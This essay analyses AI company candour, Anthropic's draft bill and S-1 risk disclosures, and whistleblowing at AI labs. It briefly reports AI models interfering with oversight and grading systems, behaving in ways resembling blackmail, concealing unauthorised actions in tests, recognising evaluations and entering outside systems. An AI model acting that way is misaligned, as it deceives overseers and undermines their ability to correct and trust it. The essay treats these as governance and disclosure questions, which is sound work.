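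A company that exposes people to a danger because "someone will build it anyway" owes them evidence for that claim, which is its whole justification. It should publish the conditions under which it would stop, its estimate of how long its rivals would take without it, and dated examples of rivals copying its safety practices. Publishing the size of its unreleased lead may help competitors, so it could show that to the embedded evaluators and let them publish a conclusion. If it has never estimated how long its rivals would take, it should say so, and people can then treat the argument as a guess.

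### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

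The bill would let the government block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

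Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. The bill's thresholds resemble those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to determine what a company must report or plan for, while the bill would use them to determine when the government may act. The requirement that harm be "imminent" seems to me a bigger problem than the threshold of 50 deaths. Officials could hardly have shown in June that OpenAI's agents were about to cause a billion dollars of damage, and the attack on Hugging Face caused far less. If officials had to wait until a swarm like the one Amodei fears was imminently dangerous, a court order might come too late.

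Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The draft spares small companies, so it is not the regulatory capture that Sacks described, but it makes it hard for the government to stop large companies, including Anthropic, which wrote it.

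Anthropic's public position on state laws has been more generous. In June it opposed overriding them unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own proposals, and wanted any override to be "surgical" (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). The draft could arguably meet that test. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted officials to be able to block the training or release of any model whose safeguards did not match its abilities, with no mention of imminent catastrophe. If Anthropic changed its mind between October and November, it should publish a new draft, because legislators vote on the wording of bills.

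### Four signs of candour

To judge whether an executive believes a warning, people can check whether the executive gives something up by issuing it, whether it is specific, whether it matches the company's lobbying and whether every audience hears the same thing. None of these tests is conclusive, and a company can pass one while failing the others.

A warning is better evidence of a company's sincerity if it costs the company more than it earns, because an insincere company would not accept the loss. Anthropic's delay has a real cost, though its share price did not fall that day. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably cost it more than publishing any essay would. Meta's delay of Muse also counts in its favour. All three companies and Google promised outside audits in a White House accord in September, but the promise is voluntary and is weak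 evidence of any one company's sincerity.

Amodei's botnet forecast is the most specific of the warnings, because it names an event, a scale of damage and a period. Evaluators could test in a simulated network whether a new model can do what he describes. OpenAI was also specific about Astra, naming the danger level the model had reached. Zuckerberg's phrase "novel safety concerns" is too vague to check. Google DeepMind's leader signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company's framework commits it to publishing risk assessments much less firmly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's does.

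The companies' political activity is easier to compare.

| Company | Federal lobbying | What it has sought or supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million in January–June 2026, $2.11 million in July–September | SB 53; its own federal bill; policies in California that favour data centres |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, then $1.53 million | A federal safety framework; antitrust protection for companies that share information |
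| Google | Regularly more than $3 million a quarter | Objected to SB 1047, the stricter California bill vetoed in 2024 |
| Meta | $5.1 million in July–September 2023 | Objected to SB 1047; two political committees that back candidates friendly to AI |

The figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) and, for Meta, Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Google and Meta also lobby on privacy, competition and much else, so their totals don't show how hard they lobby on AI safety. Federal filings list the subjects a company raised, but the company doesn't have to say which side it took.

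Much larger sums go into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money), had collected over $100 million by late 2025, more than ten times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. It generally opposes AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was among the PAC's donors. One of Meta's two committees pledged "tens of millions".

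Meta does fairly well on this sign. Its leaders long played down the danger, and it funds politicians who agree, so its position is clear. A company can be consistent in this way and still be wrong about the risk. OpenAI does worse, because it objected to SB 1047 a year after Altman had asked the Senate to license powerful models. Brockman's donation is his own, but voters who hear Altman welcome federal safety rules would want to know that his co-founder funds opponents of those rules. Google has a similar conflict between what Hassabis signed and what its lobbyists resisted. Anthropic's support for SB 53 matches its warnings, but its draft bill only partly matches them. All four companies could remove much of the doubt by publishing the position they took on each bill and any draft they gave to legislators.

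Saying the same thing to every audience is hardest for a company that wants votes, customers and investors at once. Altman reversed his position on licensing between his Senate testimony in 2023 and in 2025, though OpenAI had at least explained part of the change. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had tried to put prudence before profit. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic repeatedly told investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. It did so in a document for which it can be sued if a warning is misleading.

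## Risk factors for investors as a model of candor

Anthropic told investors about that conflict because US securities law required it to. Investors, like the public, know far less about a company's business than the company does. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress made companies describe the dangers of an investment before selling shares to the public, and let buyers sue over false statements and important omissions. No other American disclosure law can make companies pay as much for misleading people, so securities law is a natural model for disclosing catastrophic risk to everyone else.

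### What a company must tell people who buy its shares

A company going public files a registration statement with the SEC, consisting mainly of the prospectus that buyers read. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rulebook, requires the prospectus to discuss risk factors, the material factors that make buying the shares speculative or risky. The company must explain concisely how each one affects the business or the shares, and the rule discourages generic warnings. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages. Listed companies, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, also publish risk factors in their annual reports.

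Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought registered shares sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove anyone meant to deceive them, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving they investigated reasonably.

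California's SB 53 is much gentler than section 11, because it has a good-faith exception and caps penalties at $1 million. Under section 11, buyers can recover their losses up to the offering price. Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion, so its buyers could recover roughly that much at most, and only if the shares became worthless and Anthropic could not show that something else caused part of the fall.

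Suppose a developer about to sell shares knows that its new model hid an unauthorised action in 15 of 500 test tasks. Whether it must tell investors depends first on whether that fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders were told before a vote, the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Disclosing the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because it feared that nervous managers would bury shareholders in trivia. If the developer's system card had already reported the 15 cases prominently, a court might decide that leaving them out of the prospectus changed little.

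The hidden actions may never cause an accident, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) covers uncertain events. Basic Inc. denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was, and shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. So if the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, a 2 percent chance of an accident that halves its value is an expected loss of $15 billion, compared with $600 million for a 60 percent chance of losing a $1 billion contract. The Court set no minimum probability, so a developer can't omit a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. *Davis*, the polio vaccine case, reached a similar conclusion for patients.

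Developers often present safety judgements as opinions, for example "we believe that our monitoring would detect concealed actions". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had said it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out how it was reached, for instance that the company never consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, the developer's sentence about monitoring could mislead investors if nobody had tested the monitors. The Court added that a company need not mention a single junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior ones. That exception probably would not cover a company whose staff divided evenly between a 1 percent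 and a 30 percent estimate of the risk.

*Macquarie* bars private lawsuits under the SEC's general antifraud rule for pure omissions, but Justice Sotomayor noted that Congress went further in section 11, which covers a failure to state something the rules require. A developer that omitted the hidden actions from a later interview might therefore be safe, but omitting them from its prospectus could cost it billions of dollars.

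Finally, a company must not describe something as a possibility if it has already happened. In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data for about three years. According to shareholders who later sued, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators, and the executives kept quiet. The next two quarterly reports from Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the shareholders' claims about those reports go ahead, reasoning that a warning that something *could* happen can mislead people when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. So the developer with 15 concealed actions should not write only that its models "may" conceal what they do.

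### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before filing publicly on 26 October, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). SEC staff can ask for changes during this period, including fuller discussion of risks, but outsiders can't tell which ones they requested. Risk factors make up 69,800 of the public version's 240,000 words, a share Chakravorti puts at about 30 percent. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a great many risks.

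Few companies have written anything like Anthropic's main warning. In the passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down. The wording supports him, because Anthropic reported that concerns existed without saying whether its management shared them or how likely it thought a catastrophe was, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed both in public. Its lawyers could probably have defended leaving out a probability, because Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates were already part of the total mix of information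 available to investors.

Anthropic was much more direct about its own models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* and two NDTV reports, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, describe passages in which the company distinguished what had happened from what could happen, as the *Alphabet* ruling requires.

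| Subject | What Anthropic said had happened | What it said might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | People have got round them | They may do so again, or the safeguards may fall out of date |
| Security tests | Four models entered outside organisations' systems | Agents may delete data or move money before anyone can stop them |
| Oversight | Models, including its own, tried to interfere with systems that grade or oversee them | Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" |
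| Self-preservation | Some models behaved in ways "resembling blackmail" | Public concern, lawsuits and regulation |
| Theft of a model | It delayed a new model's training by more than a month to improve its defences | More pauses could delay revenue and help competitors |

Three other admissions matter to anyone relying on Anthropic's safety reports. The company told investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models, inside or outside the company, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. It called the latter "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* (2026) adds that the company tracks AI progress with indicators that may lag, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

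The draft that Reuters saw before the public filing gave no figure for spending on safety, although Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and staff. Anthropic had separately said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Investors and the public would have learned more about the company's priorities from one percentage in the prospectus than from another page of possible harms.

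Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to add new language on AI safety. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared that amendment with the 10 November version and found that Anthropic had reordered its risk factors and replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in much of the document. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the new term, but the order did not directly bind Anthropic. The company explained that it used the two terms interchangeably. This usage makes the warnings harder to follow, because a reader may wonder whether a sentence is about superintelligence as researchers use the word or about the chatbot on sale now.

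Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes 93 pages of warnings to investors, on 17 November. The next day it priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had suggested a week earlier. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, so the warnings evidently didn't deter many buyers.

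SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June. About 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, or 14 percent, covered risk, compared with 28 percent of Anthropic's October filing. Those 38 pages also had to cover rockets and satellites, which left even less space for AI. The comparison is suggestive but crude, because page counts don't measure how frankly a company describes the danger from its models. OpenAI has postponed its offering until 2027, so the public can't yet compare its risk factors with Anthropic's.

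### An accident that costs more than the company

Even a perfectly honest prospectus would leave out most of the harm. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost society $10 trillion, and the company responsible is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offer price. The expected loss to society is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most 0.01 × $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. So at least 85 percent of the expected harm falls on other people.

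The gap is wider if one counts only existing shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values those at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that people may receive later. Holders of the existing shares have an expected loss of at most $11 billion.

Now suppose the accident would cost $100 trillion. Society's expected loss rises to $1 trillion, but shareholders still expect to lose at most $15 billion, because they can't lose more than their investment. A sentence such as "a serious accident could destroy our business" would be full disclosure to investors in both cases, but somebody living near the accident would need to know which one the company meant.

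The same limit affects what a company does about the danger. If it could halve the chance of the $10 trillion accident by spending $20 billion, the lower risk would be worth $50 billion to society but only $7.5 billion to shareholders. A board that considered only shareholders would refuse. Item 105 would not clearly require the company to report that decision, since it left investors better off.

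An investor who owns shares in many companies would lose more than this, because a $10 trillion accident would damage the others too. If $4 trillion of the harm fell on other listed companies, their shareholders would have an expected loss of $40 billion. But Item 105 concerns risks to an investment in the company selling the shares, so it doesn't require the company to estimate the harm it could do to an investor's other holdings.

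Compensation would not close the gap either. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sales brought in roughly another $105 billion. Together, these would cover about 2.4 percent of a $10 trillion loss, and Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power and other infrastructure. It told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic accident. For shareholders, that means the company could go bankrupt. It also means that most victims would receive nothing, but Anthropic leaves readers to infer that.

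Before Anthropic filed, The State of AI, an online publication, predicted that the company would describe catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and liability, and it largely did. Anthropic warned that misbehaviour resembling self-preservation could bring lawsuits and public concern "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that an accident at any frontier developer could cause a backlash that hurt Anthropic's business. The rule on risk factors therefore covered harm that another developer, such as OpenAI, might do to Anthropic's shareholders, but not the much larger harm that Anthropic might do to people who own no shares.

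Buyers must also bring section 11 claims within three years of the offering, so a misleading sentence about a danger that appears in 2031 would cost Anthropic nothing under that section.

### A second document for everybody else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement" about how its products could harm other people. He bases the idea on a register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries draw on court cases, investigations, technical reports and the news, and record who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. He mentions someone in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined because she relied on software, and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic material.

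He also found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned that people may lose skills they stop using, a kind of gap his method is good at finding. His statement would make a company report who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. This information would also help with catastrophic risk, since the hidden actions in 15 of 500 tasks are most dangerous where a tired reviewer approves everything.

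The proposal has two weaknesses as a model for disclosing catastrophe, though. A register of past harms can't include an accident that has never happened, and most of his examples don't concern Anthropic's models. A public statement would also have to cover possible future harms, and give the $100 billion as prominently as the $15 billion. For each main danger, the company could estimate how many people it might hurt and how likely that is, with a range, and say who would pay. If the company has no estimate, it should say so.

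The other weakness is enforcement. Companies write a prospectus more carefully than a blog post largely because buyers can sue over it, and nobody could sue on the same terms over a voluntary public statement. Legislators could let a state attorney general enforce the statement, with penalties larger than SB 53's. They could also require independent evaluators to review it, much as accountants audit a company's finances. Without such measures, the statement would probably become another glossy report. Anthropic's risk reports are already fairly close to what Chakravorti wants, because they concern danger to other people and METR has publicly criticised one of them. But neither Anthropic's directors nor its banks risk their own money if a report is careless.

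Chakravorti thinks Anthropic has a special reason to publish such a statement because it is a public benefit corporation. This Delaware legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

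Delaware law requires less disclosure than that duty might suggest. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of the company's success. Unless its charter or bylaws require it, the company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it. Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. If he is right, they contain little of what the statute requires.

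Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance these interests. In a listed company, they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, the threshold is about 24,100 shares. A person in Kenya whom an accident might kill has no claim under this law. Directors are generally protected if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. Shareholders who wanted a public risk statement could not outvote Anthropic's founders, who jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes.

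Anthropic could commit in its charter to publishing an annual statement on harm to outsiders, reviewed by an independent evaluator. It could do this on its own, since Delaware lets a company promise more in its charter than the statute requires. This commitment would be better evidence of its public purpose than its legal form as a public benefit corporation, which any Delaware company can choose.

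### Honest disclosure or defensive disclosure

The threat of lawsuits pushes companies towards warning about everything, because leaving out a risk can be expensive and adding one takes only a few lines. A 1995 federal law also protects forecasts in a company's reports after it goes public, if they come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover the initial public offering, but judges often give weight to specific warnings there too. This can produce the flood of trivia that the Supreme Court feared in 1976. Mowshowitz calls filings like Anthropic's mostly repetitious boilerplate, and a reader of 69,800 words will struggle to tell which risks most worry the chief executive.

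Research on ordinary companies suggests that the warnings are still somewhat informative. John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them, and that investors took this into account when pricing shares. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how often risk factors named particular people, places, dates and amounts. When risk factors were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to judge the company's risk. Length by itself is therefore a poor sign of candor.

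The most useful warnings in Anthropic's filing are specific statements about the past, such as sessions of 10 to 34 hours in which its models were loose in other organisations' systems, or a month's delay in training. The *Alphabet* ruling gives companies a strong reason to disclose such events. The law puts much less pressure on statements about what may happen, where "could" is nearly always true, although most of the danger of catastrophe lies in the future. Legislators who want to borrow from securities law should copy its liability for omissions and its rule against presenting past events as hypothetical, but ask for numerical estimates of future risks.

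Fear of lawsuits can also discourage candor. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". The worry is reasonable, because a company's warnings are obvious evidence of what it knew. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. But silence would not help a developer much if courts followed *Borel* and held it to an expert's knowledge. A developer that has warned people is better placed than one that hid the same facts. Legislators could strengthen that advantage by making a prompt, specific warning count in a company's favour when a court sets damages.

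On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In its prospectus, Anthropic had told the same investors that pauses could leave it behind its competitors. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Section 11 doesn't cover remarks made after the offering. To sue over the promise, investors would have to show that Amodei knew it was false or was reckless about it, and courts tend to dismiss broad assurances as puffery. Anthropic could make the promise much easier to rely on by repeating it in its first annual report, along with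 the test results that would make it pause and how long it would wait if OpenAI did not pause.

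## When employees may warn the public

If Anthropic broke that promise, its staff would know before its investors. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports serious danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Frontier AI depends on whistleblowers more than most industries do, because outsiders can't inspect a company's internal models and officials mostly read the companies' own summaries. But employees have promised to keep their employers' secrets, and they can be wrong about the danger.

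### When whistleblowing is allowed and when it is required

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard answer in his textbook *Business Ethics*, first published in 1982. He thinks an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has exhausted the company's internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary.

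She has a duty to go public if two more hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

Michael Davis objected in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that real whistleblowers rarely prevent harm. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and testified about the decision after the shuttle exploded. A theory based on preventing harm does not easily explain why he should have testified. Davis thinks whistleblowers speak to avoid being complicit. In his view, an insider must reveal what she learned through her work if she joined the organisation voluntarily, believes it is doing serious moral wrong, and believes her work will contribute to that wrong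 unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher works at the company where half the staff put the risk of catastrophe from the next model at 1 percent and the other half put it at 30 percent. She puts it at 30 percent because she thinks a new training method will let the model hide its reasoning from the monitors. No law prohibits the method, and she can't prove that anything will go wrong.

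It makes more sense to count a serious risk as harm under De George's first condition, because if the condition required certainty, nobody could warn of a catastrophe in time. An employee may then warn the public once the board has heard her and done nothing. If the company plans to release the model next week, she can hardly be expected to wait for the board's next meeting. But she has no duty to speak if she can't document the danger. Oddly, this means that the less a company tests its models, the fewer of its employees have a duty to speak, because they have less to document.

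Davis's theory fits her case better because it concerns wrongdoing. Whatever the model does, the company wrongs people now if it assures them that its monitors work while half its staff doubt it. She can document that by comparing the system card with the internal survey. If she helped train the model, she has a duty to speak. The theory is less helpful if the company has published the survey. She would then have to show that releasing the model was itself a serious wrong, which depends on whether the risk is closer to 1 percent or 30 percent. Unlike De George's fifth condition, Davis's conditions also don't limit what she must sacrifice.

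### Loyalty, confidentiality and error

Sissela Bok thought that whistleblowing always involves some breach of loyalty. The philosopher Ronald Duska replied that nobody owes loyalty to a company, because the relationship exists for money. Loyalty to colleagues is more real, and they can lose their jobs because of a warning. That is a good reason to raise a concern with them first, but not to leave strangers in danger.

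A promise of confidentiality is a stronger reason to stay silent. The researcher agreed to protect the company's training methods, and competitors would profit if she published them. But a contract with an employee can't give a company the right to hide a danger from the people exposed to it, because they never agreed to the contract. She can usually keep most of her promise by describing the danger without revealing the methods.

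How sure an employee must be before she gives a warning depends on what the warning will cause. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model will save 300 lives if it works and kill 10,000 people if it fails. If she tells a regulator, who delays the release by two months, 50 of the 300 lives will be lost. If the regulator's checks would catch the flaw half the time, her warning does more good than harm whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 percent (0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 50). If she goes to the press and the outcry permanently stops the release, all 300 lives will be lost and the threshold is 3 percent. She therefore needs better evidence to go to the press than to the regulator, though a 30 percent chance of failure would justify telling either.

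### Whom to tell

A regulator can demand documents and keep them confidential, so an employee can bring it a reasonable suspicion, including technical details, and let officials look for proof. This works only if the regulator understands the problem and has the power to act. If it does nothing, which *Tarasoff* suggests is possible, the employee has a stronger case for warning the public.

An outside safety organisation such as METR or Redwood Research is often better able to judge whether an employee's warning is correct. But it can't compel the company to do anything, and it may depend on the company for access or have signed its own confidentiality agreement. The employee should remove trade secrets the organisation doesn't need and use a channel the company has approved. If there isn't one, she should first ask for one in writing.

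Journalists can reach voters and legislators, but they can't take a story back once it is published, and attackers will read it too. Before leaking confidential material to the press, an employee should have tried the other routes for raising her concern or have good reason to think they are closed. She should also distinguish what she saw from what she fears. She needs much less justification to give only her opinion, because that reveals no secrets.

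### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI backed down and Altman said he was embarrassed.

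These agreements harmed the public as well as the employees. When former staff don't criticize a company, people tend to assume they saw nothing alarming. OpenAI paid for its former employees' silence and hid that it had done so, which encouraged people to make that assumption even though it might have been false.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the six who signed anonymously were all among them. They asked companies to accept four principles:

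- not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding money an employee has earned
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, provided that employees protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

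The fourth principle resembles De George's third condition, except that employees may go straight to the public as long as no adequate process exists. That exception is sensible, since nobody can exhaust a procedure that the company hasn't created. But it leaves the employee to judge whether a process is adequate, and the company will often disagree with her.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. On X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*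 adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon published no documents, and his warning was mostly an opinion about the industry. De George's internal steps hardly apply to it, because Anthropic's management already knew about the danger and couldn't have slowed the whole industry. Davis's theory fits his case better. He had helped make the models powerful, and resigning ended his contribution but didn't remove his past work from them.

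Readers could not check Coxon's claim about what executives say in private. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 100 million views within days and credits it with uniting three senators, including Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, behind a safety bill. OpenAI's agents had been in the news all summer, so the post probably wasn't the only reason the senators united.

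### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dismissals.

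Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, which lets people monitor what the models are planning. Over the summer, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide those steps. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact.

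On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told the *Journal* that it had not approved Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In its favour, OpenAI had publicly endorsed the pacing letter, which 394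 of its employees signed, and the three had criticised the company openly while they worked there. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Korbak saying he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid and unsure of the rules. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she opened one by mistake, reported it immediately, and had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. Greenblatt denies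 giving The Information any confidential material.

Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation. They help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the timing is awkward for OpenAI. The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

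Nothing published so far settles who is right. OpenAI may fairly protect the design of its models, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check what someone shared. But OpenAI hasn't identified the information or explained how the researchers could have known they were breaking a rule. Even if OpenAI was right about the facts, dismissing three people who dealt with outside evaluators, and giving no written explanation, would lead their colleagues to avoid evaluators.

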